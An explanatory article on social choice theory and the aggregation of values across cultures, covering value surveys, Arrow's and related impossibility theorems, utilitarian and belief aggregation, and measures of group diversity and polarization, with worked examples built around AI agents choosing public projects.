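# Combining the values of culturally diverse agents: social choice and the effect of diversity on collective decisions

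## What does it mean to aggregate values across cultures?

To aggregate values is to combine what several people or agents care about into one collective decision. Social choice theory, a field shared by economists, philosophers and mathematicians, is the study of rules for doing this. Where a group's members come from plays no part in most of the theory. The task seems harder when they come from different cultures, because they may disagree about what is worth having as well as how to get it.

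Suppose five agents from five countries must choose which public projects to fund. An agent here is any person or AI system that can hold priorities and vote. Cities hold similar votes, called participatory budgeting, in which residents choose how to spend a public budget. *Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) gave this task to AI agents, each of which had to pick four projects from a list of thirteen. The list included a religious heritage festival, a network of public safety cameras, a job creation programme and a green energy scheme. We can use these four projects, with some invented numbers, to show how the agents' values lead to a collective result.

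### From values to votes to a result

Suppose the first member cares about tradition, security and nature, and gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Those three numbers are a value profile: one agent's answers or priorities across a set of values. The profile alone does not settle the vote, because the member also needs a view of how far each project serves each value, say on a scale from −1 (works against it) to 1 (serves it fully). The priorities and these judgements together make up a value system. To get from there to a preference, multiply each judgement by its weight and add up the row:

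| Project | Tradition (0.5) | Security (0.3) | Nature (0.2) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heritage festival | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Safety cameras | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Job creation | 0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.17 |
| Green energy | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

So this member ranks the festival first, then cameras, jobs and energy. A second member has the same weights but comes from a place where the police have used cameras against people like them. This member scores the cameras at −0.4 for security, which lowers the cameras' total to −0.12 and moves them from second place to last. The two members disagree about what to fund even though they share a value profile.

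Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, build their definition of a value system around this possibility. It has four parts: the values relevant in the context, the available alternatives, the individual's view of how far each alternative promotes or demotes each value, and the individual's preferences among the values. In their example, Western mourners show respect at a funeral by wearing black and Asian mourners by wearing white. This oversimplifies Asian customs, but the point holds. They also tie a value system to its context, since the same person may put freedom before safety in ordinary times and reverse the order in a pandemic.

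The weighted sum is a modelling convenience, and people don't calculate one when they vote. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's looser account (2022), most actions bear on several values at once, and the trade-off among the competing values guides what people do, mostly without their noticing. They become aware of their values when an action would serve one they cherish but damage another.

The form of the ballot then determines how much of a member's value system is recorded. A ranking ballot records the order of the projects but not the gaps between them. An approval ballot records only which projects the member supports. A score ballot records the gaps, but adding up scores assumes that one member's 0.40 means as much as another's. In a 2020 consultation that Lera-Leri and colleagues analyse, residents of a Dutch municipality used a kind of score ballot, each spreading 100 points over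 six energy policies.

The full list of everyone's ballots is the preference profile. For the five members it might look like this:

| Member | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Festival | Cameras | Jobs | Energy |
| 2 | Festival | Energy | Cameras | Jobs |
| 3 | Energy | Jobs | Cameras | Festival |
| 4 | Cameras | Energy | Jobs | Festival |
| 5 | Jobs | Energy | Cameras | Festival |

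An aggregation rule turns this profile into one collective result, and different rules can produce different results from the same profile. If the group funds the project with the most first choices, the festival wins with two. If each member approves their top two projects and the group funds the most approved project, green energy wins with four approvals, against two for each of the others.

Instead of voting, a group can also merge its members' value systems, for instance by averaging their weights and judgements, and then use the merged system to rank the projects. This requires knowing the value systems, but researchers often know only people's choices. In the Dutch consultation, the analysts estimated how each resident ranked the values from the points that resident gave to policies. If a resident gave four policies 30, 40, 10 and 20 points, a value relevant to all four scored 100,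 while a value relevant only to the first three scored 80 and so ranked lower in that resident's estimated ranking.

### How researchers measure cultural values

Most of the data on values across countries come from two survey programmes. The World Values Survey has run in waves since 1981 in over 120 countries (*World Values Survey (WVS)*, Center for Political Studies, University of Michigan). The European Values Study began the same year with 16 countries and covered 37 in its 2017 wave (*EVS in a nutshell*, from the Swiss data centre FORS). The two programmes share a core of questions. Their joint dataset for 2017 to 2022 holds 102 surveys with more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study. Both programmes have new waves under way. The World Values Survey started its eighth in January 2024, and the first country in the European Values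 Study's *Survey 2026* began fieldwork in December 2025.

In an early item of the World Values Survey's seventh-wave questionnaire, the interviewer asks how important family, friends, leisure time, politics, work and religion each are in the respondent's life. The interviewer codes the answers from 1 ("very important") to 4 ("not at all important"). Someone who cares a great deal about family and work, somewhat less about friends and leisure, only a little about religion and not at all about politics might have the value profile (1, 2, 2, 4, 1, 3). This profile has six entries, while those that Xu and colleagues compare have 223.

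Small differences in wording can affect such numbers. The European Values Study's *Master Questionnaire* (2018) has the same item, but its third answer is "not important" where the World Values Survey has "not very important". A lukewarm believer could reasonably pick the third answer in the World Values Survey and the second in the European Values Study.

Both surveys mix broad priorities with opinions on subjects such as divorce or immigration. Schwartz's theory is meant to identify the priorities underlying such opinions. Schwartz (2021), *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, starts from the premise that every society has to meet people's biological needs, coordinate their dealings with each other and keep the group alive. Ten basic values follow from those requirements, so people everywhere should recognise all ten, even if they rank them differently.

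| Value | What a person who holds it wants |
| --- | --- |
| Self-direction | To think and act independently |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of their society |
| Power | Control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability, for themselves and society |
| Conformity | To avoid upsetting others or breaking norms |
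| Tradition | To keep the customs of their culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The good of the people close to them |
| Universalism | The good of all people and of nature |

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Values that are easy to pursue together in a single act, such as tradition and conformity, are next to each other, and values that conflict are on opposite sides. One axis contrasts openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) with conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and the other contrasts self-enhancement (power, achievement) with self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism sits between openness to change and self-enhancement. Because the circle is a continuum, later versions of the theory can divide it into 19 narrower values without contradicting the ten.

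Asking people directly how much they value "power" works badly if they have never put their values into words, so Schwartz's later questionnaires use short portraits of people. One reads "It is important to her to have a good time", and respondents rate how much this person is like them. Researchers then work out each respondent's priorities from the ratings, because what people do depends more on how they rank a value against their other values than on how highly they rate it on its own.

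Researchers disagree about whether the same survey answer means the same thing in different countries. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) review this literature in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. One group of critics finds that value scores from the World Values Survey cannot be meaningfully compared outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Scores from Schwartz's portraits, as the European Social Survey uses them, are more comparable across countries, though that evidence comes largely from Europe. Some of the measured distance between, say, a Nigerian and a Swedish profile may therefore come from differences in how people read the questions.

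### One agent for a whole country

Much of the research treats a country as a single voter, but studies construct that voter in different ways. Xu and colleagues build a country's profile from the most common answer to each question. Lera-Leri and colleagues instead record how answers are split, which preserves the minority views that the first method drops. For example, they record Spain's preference for religiosity over permissiveness as 0.40 because about 40% of Spaniards in the survey considered religion important.

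The majority method can also give a country a profile that none of its citizens has. Suppose three citizens answer three yes-or-no questions, and each says no to a different question and yes to the other two. The majority says yes to every question, so the country's profile is (yes, yes, yes).

Aggregating the values of AI agents involves the further step of creating the agents. Xu and colleagues create each national agent with a short instruction that names a country and tells a language model to answer from that culture's typical values. They deliberately leave out age, income and religion. The votes therefore come from a language model's representation of a typical Brazilian or Kenyan.

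How much this matters depends on how much of human disagreement is between countries rather than within them. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found more consensus than disagreement on value priorities across countries, and took this to refute strong claims that culture determines values. Other scholars cited by Wightman and colleagues defend the nation as a powerful cultural unit, with more influence than demographic differences within it. Anthropologists have long objected to equating country with culture, and *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) applies this objection to AI model tests that assign norms by nationality. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), participants agreed with each other least when they judged scenarios from their own country.

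A country label probably carries some information about values, but it is a poor guide to any one person's values. A group of five agents that each represent a country also captures only the differences between countries, so disagreements among Spaniards, for example, are lost before the agents vote.

### What it would mean for diversity to change the outcome

An outcome can change in which option wins, how support for that option is spread, or how good that option is, and evidence about one of these is not evidence about the others.

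A change of winner is the easiest effect to see. If members 3, 4 and 5 are replaced with three people who rank the projects as member 1 does, the festival now wins under the approval rule with five approvals, and green energy is left with one.

Support can become narrower or wider while the winner stays the same. If members 1, 2 and 5 of the original five were replaced by people who rank the projects as member 3 does, energy would still win, now with five approvals. But jobs would have four, cameras one and the festival none, whereas every project had at least two before. This may make no practical difference if the budget covers only one project, but it does if the budget covers three, or if politicians look at the losing totals when they plan next year's spending.

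Diversity can change the quality of a group's decisions only if there is some standard of quality besides the vote count. If the group's task is to pick the project that will prevent the most deaths from cold homes, and one project would in fact prevent the most, one can check whether mixed groups pick it more often than uniform ones. Where no such fact exists, "better" has to mean something else, such as that more members can accept the result or that the procedure treated them fairly, and people with different values may disagree about that too.

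Two causes can produce any of these changes. A composition effect arises because different members cast different votes, as in both replacements above. Anyone with privately completed ballots can calculate it by counting them in different groupings. An interaction effect arises because members vote differently depending on who else is in the group. Suppose member 1, after an evening with the other four, approves energy instead of cameras. Energy then has all five approvals, though the group's members are the same. A researcher cannot detect this effect from private ballots and has to observe the same members in different groups. The direction of the effect is not obvious in advance, because other members can persuade people, press them to conform, or make them hold their original views more firmly. A mixed group might well start with a wide spread of support and have a narrow one after discussion.

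A composition effect is not necessarily an effect of diversity. The group that funded the festival was more uniform than the original five, but it also leaned towards tradition. The group built around member 3 was just as uniform, and it funded energy, as the mixed group had. Comparing one mixed group with one uniform group cannot show whether diversity caused a result, because it does not separate how far apart the members are from where they stand on average.

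### Origins of the subject

The mathematics of combining preferences is older than the interest in culture. Ramon Llull, a Majorcan philosopher, described methods of election in 1299, but scholars lost track of the manuscript and rediscovered it only in the twenty-first century. The continuous history starts in the 1780s with two members of the Academy of Sciences in Paris. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed giving each option points for its place on every ballot and adding them up, a method now called the Borda count. The Marquis de Condorcet preferred to compare options two at a time and look for one that beats every other, now called a Condorcet winner. He also saw that there may be none, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern known as a majority cycle. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow considered all possible rules and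 proved that none for ranking three or more options meets a short list of modest-looking conditions.

AI researchers came to this literature recently, for two reasons. Some build groups of AI agents with different cultural identities and need to know what such a group will decide. Others train language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and have to produce one model from judgements that conflict. In 2024 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and eleven co-authors argued in a position paper that social choice theory should guide how developers handle this disagreement. A developer who pools the judgements has already applied an aggregation rule, often without having compared it with any other.

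## Can any rule combine conflicting values fairly?

When there are three or more options, no rule can combine conflicting values fairly if fairness means meeting every condition Kenneth Arrow set out in 1951. But a group can often do without one of the conditions, and the best one to give up depends on how its members disagree.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered rules that take a full ranking from each member and return one ranking for the group. He proved that no such rule meets all five of these conditions:

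| Condition | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings the members submit |
| Consistency | If the group ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C |
| Pareto principle | If every member ranks A above B, so does the group |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of A and B depends only on how each member orders A and B |
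| No dictator | There is no member whose preferences the group adopts whatever the others want |

Scoring functions that AI developers train on people's pooled judgements can violate even the Pareto principle, which seems a minimal requirement. Independence is more demanding, and the Borda count violates it. In the example of five ballots over the festival, cameras, jobs and energy, the Borda count gives each project three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Cameras get 8 points and jobs 7. If members 3 and 5, who ranked cameras third and the festival last, swap those two, cameras fall to 6 points and jobs overtake them, although nobody has changed how they rank cameras against jobs.

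Majority voting on pairs of options passes the independence test, because a vote between cameras and jobs uses only the members' opinions of those two. It fails on consistency. Three members are enough to produce a majority cycle:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Festival | Cameras | Jobs |
| 2 | Cameras | Jobs | Festival |
| 3 | Jobs | Festival | Cameras |

The festival beats cameras, cameras beat jobs, and jobs beat the festival, each by two votes to one. Whichever project the group funds, two of the three members would have preferred the same alternative.

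A standard proof of the theorem relies on the same three ballots. A coalition is decisive if, whenever all its members rank two options the same way, the group adopts that ranking. The whole group is decisive by the Pareto principle. The proof shows that every decisive coalition of two or more people contains a smaller decisive one, so some single person must be decisive.

Suppose members 1 and 2 are decisive together. Both rank cameras above jobs, so the group does too. If the group ranks the festival above jobs, it sides with member 1 against the other two. If it does not, jobs rank at least as high as the festival, so cameras must rank above the festival, and the group sides with member 2 against the other two. Either way, one member prevails alone on one pair of options. By independence, that member will prevail on that pair whenever the others oppose them, whatever anyone thinks of the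 remaining options.

This power then extends to every other pair. Suppose member 1 prevails in ranking the festival above jobs. Suppose also that member 1 ranks the festival first, jobs second and energy third, while the others rank jobs above both the festival and energy. The group ranks the festival above jobs because member 1 does, and jobs above energy because everyone does, so it must rank the festival above energy. This holds however the others rank the festival against energy, so member 1 decides that pair too. Repeating the step with other options makes member 1 a dictator. The same reasoning works in a larger group with blocs of people in place of the three members, and if each country is a single voter, the dictator is a country.

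Arrow's theorem does not show that voting rules usually fail. Arrow later remarked that most systems will not work badly all the time, and political scientists have found that majority cycles are fairly rare in real elections.

### Two options, and dishonest ballots

With only two options there can be no cycle. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority is the only rule that gives a result for every set of votes, treats all members alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. This is a good argument for majority voting on a yes-or-no question, but it considers each decision separately. Under majority rule, a cultural minority with 40% of the votes can lose a hundred decisions in a row, even though the rule meets all of May's conditions.

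In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any rule for picking one winner from ranked ballots sometimes rewards a member for misreporting their preferences, provided that the rule doesn't use chance, at least three options could win, and no member is a dictator. In the five-member group, the festival wins with two first choices. Member 4, who ranks the festival last, can put energy first instead of cameras, which ties energy with the festival. If the group breaks ties alphabetically, energy wins.

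Ballots are an imperfect record of what people value. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) points out that a candidate can win every vote even though some voters preferred somebody else.

### Which ways out suit a culturally mixed group?

One solution is to give up unrestricted domain, on the grounds that some combinations of rankings will not occur. The best-known restriction, which the economist Duncan Black found in the 1940s, requires preferences to be single-peaked. In a vote on how many cameras to install, this means that each member likes a number less the further it is above or below their ideal. Suppose the five members' ideals are 0, 20, 40, 70 and 100. Then 40 beats any lower number with the votes of the three members whose ideal is 40 or more, and any higher number with the votes of the three whose ideal is 40 or less.

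How far apart the members are makes no difference here. The last member could want 10,000 cameras and 40 would still win. The trouble comes from a member who thinks that cameras work only if they cover the whole town, and so prefers 100 to 0 and 0 to 40. Such a member doesn't see the options as lying on a line with compromises in the middle.

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1966 that a weaker restriction, called value restriction, is enough to prevent majority cycles if the number of members is odd and nobody is indifferent between options. Among any three options, there must be one that no member ranks first, or one that no member ranks second, or one that no member ranks third. The three-member cycle above fails this condition because every project comes first once, second once and third once.

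These restrictions seem plausible across cultures when the question is how much of one thing to have, and less plausible when the choice is among several different things. A group that disagrees only about tradition versus openness to change can probably order its projects along a single line. If it also disagrees about self-enhancement versus self-transcendence, the second axis of Schwartz's circle, one line may no longer fit everyone's preferences. Value restriction can still hold if the options include compromises that no culture considers the worst.

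Giving up independence is the most common way around the impossibility result in practice, since anyone who uses the Borda count does so. Irrelevant options can then affect the result, which gives influence to whoever writes the list of options. This matters more if the list comes from one of the cultures in the group.

A group can also relax consistency. Gibbard showed that if the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be, a rule that meets Arrow's other requirements gives power to an oligarchy, a set of members who can decide anything together and who each have a veto. The oligarchy may include everyone, and then the group prefers A to B only when all its members do. Delegations from different cultures might well accept this rule. It protects minorities, but most disputed questions end in a tie, which usually favours the existing arrangement.

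### Objecting to other people's private lives

A rule based on unanimity keeps the Pareto principle, which few people would give up. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) found that this principle conflicts with personal freedom. He started from the common complaint that majority rule is illiberal. If you prefer pink walls to white ones in your own home, it shouldn't matter that most people would prefer white.

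Sen's liberty condition requires only that at least two people each determine the group's preference between one pair of options that differ only in some private matter. Even this much liberty is incompatible with the Pareto principle if the rule has to work for all preferences and must not produce cycles. The proof does not use independence.

In Sen's example, two people could read the only copy of the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it than let the other person enjoy it. The other person would most like the prude to have to read it, then to read it themselves, and thinks it a waste if nobody does. The prude's preference decides that nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it. Both prefer the prude reading it to the other person reading it. The other person's preference decides that their reading it is better than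 nobody reading it. These three judgements form a cycle, which Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* describes as tying the liberal society in knots.

There is no paradox when one cultural group drinks alcohol at home and another, which does not drink, wants it to stop. The drinkers' preference settles the matter, and the objection gets no weight. The Pareto principle does not apply because the groups do not agree on anything.

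It is different if both groups have a practice that the other dislikes. Suppose group A drinks at home and thinks that eating meat is wrong, while group B eats meat at home and thinks that drinking is wrong. Each group minds the other's practice more than it values its own:

| Rank | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Only A continues | Only B continues |
| 2 | Neither continues | Neither continues |
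| 3 | Both continue | Both continue |
| 4 | Only B continues | Only A continues |

Group A decides whether it drinks at home, and it prefers "only A continues" to "neither continues", so the collective ranking must put "only A" above "neither". Group B decides whether it eats meat at home, and it prefers "both continue" to "only A continues", so the collective ranking must put "both" above "only A". But A and B both prefer "neither" to "both", so the Pareto principle requires "neither" to rank above "both", which completes a cycle. If B didn't care whether A drank, B would no longer prefer "neither" to "both", and the conflict would disappear.

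Gibbard replied in *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974) that people can waive their rights and sometimes have good reason to. If A insists on drinking, B can insist on eating meat, and A then ends up with "both", which A likes less than "neither". So A should waive the right, as should B, and the result is "neither". In effect the two groups make a treaty, but each would still prefer to break it in private, and enforcing it would mean checking what people eat and drink at home.

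Yew-Kwang Ng argued in *The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971) that impossibility results of this kind arise because the rules ignore how strongly people feel. Counting strength of preference can solve the paradox, though Ng accepted that this requires some comparison between people. This approach also makes liberty depend on how much others object. If the vegetarians in group A became upset enough, their distress would outweigh group B's interest in its own dinner, which is the kind of interference a right is meant to prevent.

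Changing the theory of freedom does not obviously help. The philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account defines freedom as not being under anyone else's arbitrary power, but Christian List argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that it is open to a version of the same paradox. Sen ended the original paper by suggesting that liberty may depend less on rules for social choice than on people learning to respect each other's personal choices. For two cultures that live side by side, this seems more realistic than a treaty about what each may eat, but it changes their preferences instead of combining them.

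### Adding up strengths of preference

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. Arrow first thought information about strength of preference was meaningless, but later called this a mistake. A group that can use such information can add up its members' utilities, which are numbers that measure how much each member wants each outcome.

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) gave a powerful argument for adding up members' utilities. He assumed that each member judges a risky prospect by its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. He also assumed that the group judges prospects by expected utility, and that it is indifferent between two prospects whenever all of its members are. It follows that the group's utility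 is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana scores 1 and a coconut 0 on each person's scale. Let an apple score 0.6 for Ann, which means that she would be just as happy with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. Let a strawberry score 0.8 for Bob. To find the value to the group of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, compare two coin tosses:

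| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Second toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Both tosses give Ann a half chance of an apple and Bob a half chance of a strawberry. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the tosses, so the group must be too. The group values each toss at the average of its two outcomes, and two coconuts count as 0, so the apple and strawberry together are worth the apple alone plus the strawberry alone. The apple alone is worth 0.6 times a weight for Ann, and the strawberry alone is worth 0.8 times a weight for Bob. Ann's weight is the group's value for giving her a banana and Bob a coconut, and Bob's is defined similarly.

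One objection to the step about the coins is that a group that cares about equal outcomes might prefer the first toss even though neither member does. The two members do well or badly together in the first toss, but one always does better than the other in the second.

Sen made a different objection, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept. The utilities in the theorem represent choices between gambles and need not measure how well off people are. If utility were the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units of well-being each would have a total utility of about 4.5, while a pair with 10 and 0 would have about 3.2. The group would prefer the equal pair, although both pairs have the same total well-being.

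The weights are the bigger difficulty for a culturally mixed group, because the theorem does not supply them. Suppose one member gives the festival 0.40 and cameras 0.27, and another gives the festival 0.20 and cameras 0.30. The festival wins by 0.60 to 0.57. Doubling the second member's numbers changes none of that member's choices, even between gambles, but cameras then win by 0.87 to 0.80. Deciding which scale is right requires comparing what the festival means to one person with what cameras mean to another.

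Harsanyi thought that people compare utilities between persons all the time, for example when they consider which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. His later dictionary entry, *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008), distinguishes two kinds of comparison. Adding utilities requires comparing differences, meaning how much more one person gains from a change than another does. A rule that favours the worst-off person, as in John Rawls's theory of justice, requires comparing levels, meaning how well off each person is. Harsanyi expected significant errors in both, particularly about people whose cultural and social background is very different from one's own, but he denied that the possibility of error makes the comparisons meaningless.

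Harsanyi was less confident about cultural activities. Someone unmoved by an esoteric kind of abstract art may be unable to tell whether its admirers truly enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. Harsanyi thought it fortunate that very few public decisions depend on such hard comparisons, but a vote between a religious heritage festival and safety cameras may be one that does.

One practical fix is to rescale every member's utilities to run from 0 to 1, but this treats someone who barely cares which option is chosen the same as someone whose way of life depends on the result.

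### Unanimous votes that rest on conflicting beliefs

People from different cultures often disagree about what a policy will do as well as what they want from it. When they disagree about both, even a unanimous vote can be misleading.

Suppose a dam will either attract industry and jobs or, if investors stay away, leave a large wetland. Group A values the jobs at +10 and a wetland, which would ruin its pastures, at −15. It thinks there is a 90% chance of jobs. Group B values a wetland at +10 for its fishing and industry at −15, and thinks there is a 90% chance of a wetland. Both groups value having no dam at 0.

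| | Jobs | Wetland | Expected value at own belief | Expected value at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | +10 | −15 | +7.5 | −2.5 |
| Group B | −15 | +10 | +7.5 | −2.5 |

Both groups vote for the dam, but if they averaged their beliefs, both would expect to lose by it. If their utilities are comparable and count equally, the dam is a net loss in either case, because their total utility is −5 whether it brings jobs or a wetland.

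Several theorems show that this doesn't depend on the particular numbers. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers procedures that form a group belief from the members' beliefs and group values from the members' values, and then maximise expected utility. The procedure must adopt any belief that all members share, and must never choose an option if everyone prefers the same alternative. The only procedures that meet both requirements take the group's beliefs from a single member.

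Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995 for members and groups that follow the standard axioms of expected utility with subjective probabilities. Under some technical conditions, a group that respects unanimous strict preferences must copy either one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. No rule works if the group must also be indifferent whenever all its members are, and prefer one option to another whenever at least one member does and no member prefers the reverse.

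One can respond by giving up either expected utility for the group or the Pareto principle. Mongin favours giving up the Pareto principle, arguing that agreement carries authority only when people also agree on their reasons. In Mongin's example, a poor country considers building a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One camp wants the bridge because it expects trade to end a way of life it considers backward. The other loves that way of life and wants the bridge because it expects a little extra convenience and no other change. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and holds that it gives an outside funder no reason either to build the bridge or to refuse.

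The argument also applies without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One camp wants to end the traditional way of life and tolerates the poor becoming more comfortable, while the second camp wants to help the poor and tolerates the loss of the traditional way of life. Mongin counts their shared support for the bridge as spurious too. That seems too strict, because most coalitions consist of people who support a package for different reasons, and nobody here is mistaken about what they will get.

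By Mongin's standard, much ordinary political agreement would carry no authority. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, object only to agreement that depends on conflicting beliefs. They defend trade between people with different tastes because tastes cannot be wrong, whereas incompatible beliefs suggest that at least one party is mistaken. They therefore count a unanimous preference only if a single shared belief could justify it for everyone. The dam fails this test because group A gains only if the chance of jobs is above 60%, and group B only if it is below 40%.

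In the earlier *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) propose limiting the Pareto principle to options whose odds everyone agrees on. Their motivating example is two gentlemen who agree to a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning. Under the limited principle, if all members are indifferent between two options with agreed odds, society must be indifferent too. They prove that this holds exactly when society's probabilities and utilities are each a weighted sum of the members'. This supports averaging the two groups' beliefs about the dam, although the theorem does not require equal weights.

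Averaging can go wrong when people have private information. In Mongin's example, two people each draw a ball from an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones, put it back, and tell nobody what they saw. An observer then asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will assume that the other person drew black, and answer "odd". If both answer "odd", both must have drawn white, so the observer should conclude that the total is two, an even number, even though both people believe it is probably odd. *Bayesian social aggregation* (*Theoretical Economics*, 2024) similarly criticizes the 2004 condition because it can force society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling what they know.

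Researchers also disagree about how to average. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that if a group must revise its beliefs correctly as evidence comes in, it has to combine values by adding but beliefs by multiplying. This doesn't change the result for the dam, because the groups' beliefs are symmetrical. But if their beliefs were 90% and 50%, equal weights would give 70% by the ordinary average and 75% by Dietrich's method.

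All of these repairs require knowing why people voted as they did, but a ballot on the dam records only that there were two votes in favour. Even a group that asks for reasons may struggle to separate beliefs from values. The member who scored safety cameras at −0.4 for security may be predicting how the police will use them, and evidence could change that score. But if the member regards being watched as a loss of security in itself, no evidence about the police would settle the matter.

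## How is a group's diversity measured, and does it make majority voting fail?

Two groups can have the same average diversity even if one holds a wide range of views and the other is split into two hostile camps. Only the first is at risk of a majority cycle, so a single diversity score doesn't reliably show whether majority voting will work.

### Distances between value profiles

Xu and colleagues measure how far apart two agents are with a version of ordinary straight-line distance. For each survey question, they square the gap between the two answers. They add up the squares, take the square root, and divide by the largest value this could have had:

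distance = √(sum of squared gaps) ÷ √(sum of squared largest possible gaps)

Suppose two agents answer three questions on a four-point scale, one with (1, 2, 4) and the other with (2, 4, 1). The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, and their squares add up to 14. The largest possible gap on each question is 3, so the sum of squares can be at most 27. The distance is √(14/27), or about 0.72, on a scale from 0 for identical answers to 1 for opposite extremes on every question.

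A group's pairwise diversity is the average of this distance over all pairs of members. Xu and colleagues multiply this average by 100, which gives 44.07 for the majority answers of Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand.

Because the gaps are squared, one gap of three points counts as much as nine gaps of one point. Questions with longer scales also count for more, since a ten-point question can add as much as 81 to the sum and a four-point question at most 9. The score therefore depends partly on how many points the survey's designers put on each scale.

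A spread-out group and a divided one can have the same average distance over all pairs. Suppose four members answer nine yes-or-no questions. In one group, two members say yes to everything and two say no to everything. Four of the six pairs are at distance 1 and two are at distance 0, so the average is 0.67. In another group, all four members agree on three questions, and any two of them disagree on four of the other six. Every pair is at distance √(4/9), so the average is again 0.67.

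Xu and colleagues' second measure gives these groups different scores. It averages only the distances in a minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects every member to the rest, directly or through others. Four members need three links. The divided group has one link of length 1 between the camps and two of length 0 inside them, for an average of 0.33. The measure leaves out the other three pairs with a member in each camp because they repeat the same disagreement. The spread-out group still scores 0.67.

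However, a low score on this measure does not prove that a group has camps. If four members answer a single four-point question with 1, 2, 3 and 4, each link has length 0.33, so they score the same as a group that answers 1, 1, 4 and 4. The five countries above have a tree score of 39.37, close to their pairwise score of 44.07, which suggests that their majority answers do not fall into two tight clusters.

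### Spread out or split into camps?

Measuring diversity in votes raises the same problem as measuring it in values. A common measure of agreement is the difference between the share of members who prefer one option and the share who prefer another, averaged over all pairs of options. Some researchers have used the reverse of this number to measure diversity, and others to measure polarization. In *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023) argue that it measures only disagreement.

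Their own indices measure the distance between two rankings as the number of swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn one into the other. The researchers find the single ranking closest to all the members' ballots, then the best two rankings if each member counts only the distance to the nearer one, then the best three, and so on. Adding a second ranking removes most of the distance if the group consists of two camps, but leaves a good deal of it if the group is spread out.

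We can work this out for three groups of six members who rank the festival, cameras and jobs:

| Group | Average distance between members, in swaps | Agreement | Diversity | Polarization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six have the same ranking | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three have one ranking and three its reverse | 1.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Each of the six possible rankings appears once | 1.8 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

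In both of the divided groups, the best single ranking is a total of 9 swaps from the ballots, the maximum possible. With two rankings, the total falls to 0 for the camps and 4 for the spread-out group. The polarization index is this fall divided by the maximum, so it is 9/9 for the camps and 5/9 for the spread-out group.

The diversity index is the sum of the totals for one ranking, two rankings and so on, each divided by the number of rankings used. For the spread-out group this gives 9 + 4/2 + 3/3 + 2/4 + 1/5 = 12.7. Dividing by 18, the number of members times the greatest possible distance between two ballots, gives 0.71.

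With only three options, every ranking is fairly close to one of two opposites, so even a group with no camps can have a polarization of 0.56. A group that contains every possible ranking equally often scores 0.232 with eight options and 0.024 with 500. Polarization scores are therefore hard to compare between votes with different numbers of options.

Knowing which options divide a group can be more useful than having one index for the whole group. Colley, Grandi and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation*, split the members by whether they prefer a given option to some other one, and compare the option's average Borda score in the two subgroups. They repeat this for every other option and average the results. If three members rank the festival first, cameras second and jobs third, and three have the reverse order, the festival and jobs both score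 1, the maximum. Cameras score 0 because everyone ranks them second. The measure therefore identifies cameras as a possible compromise, which an index for the whole group would miss.

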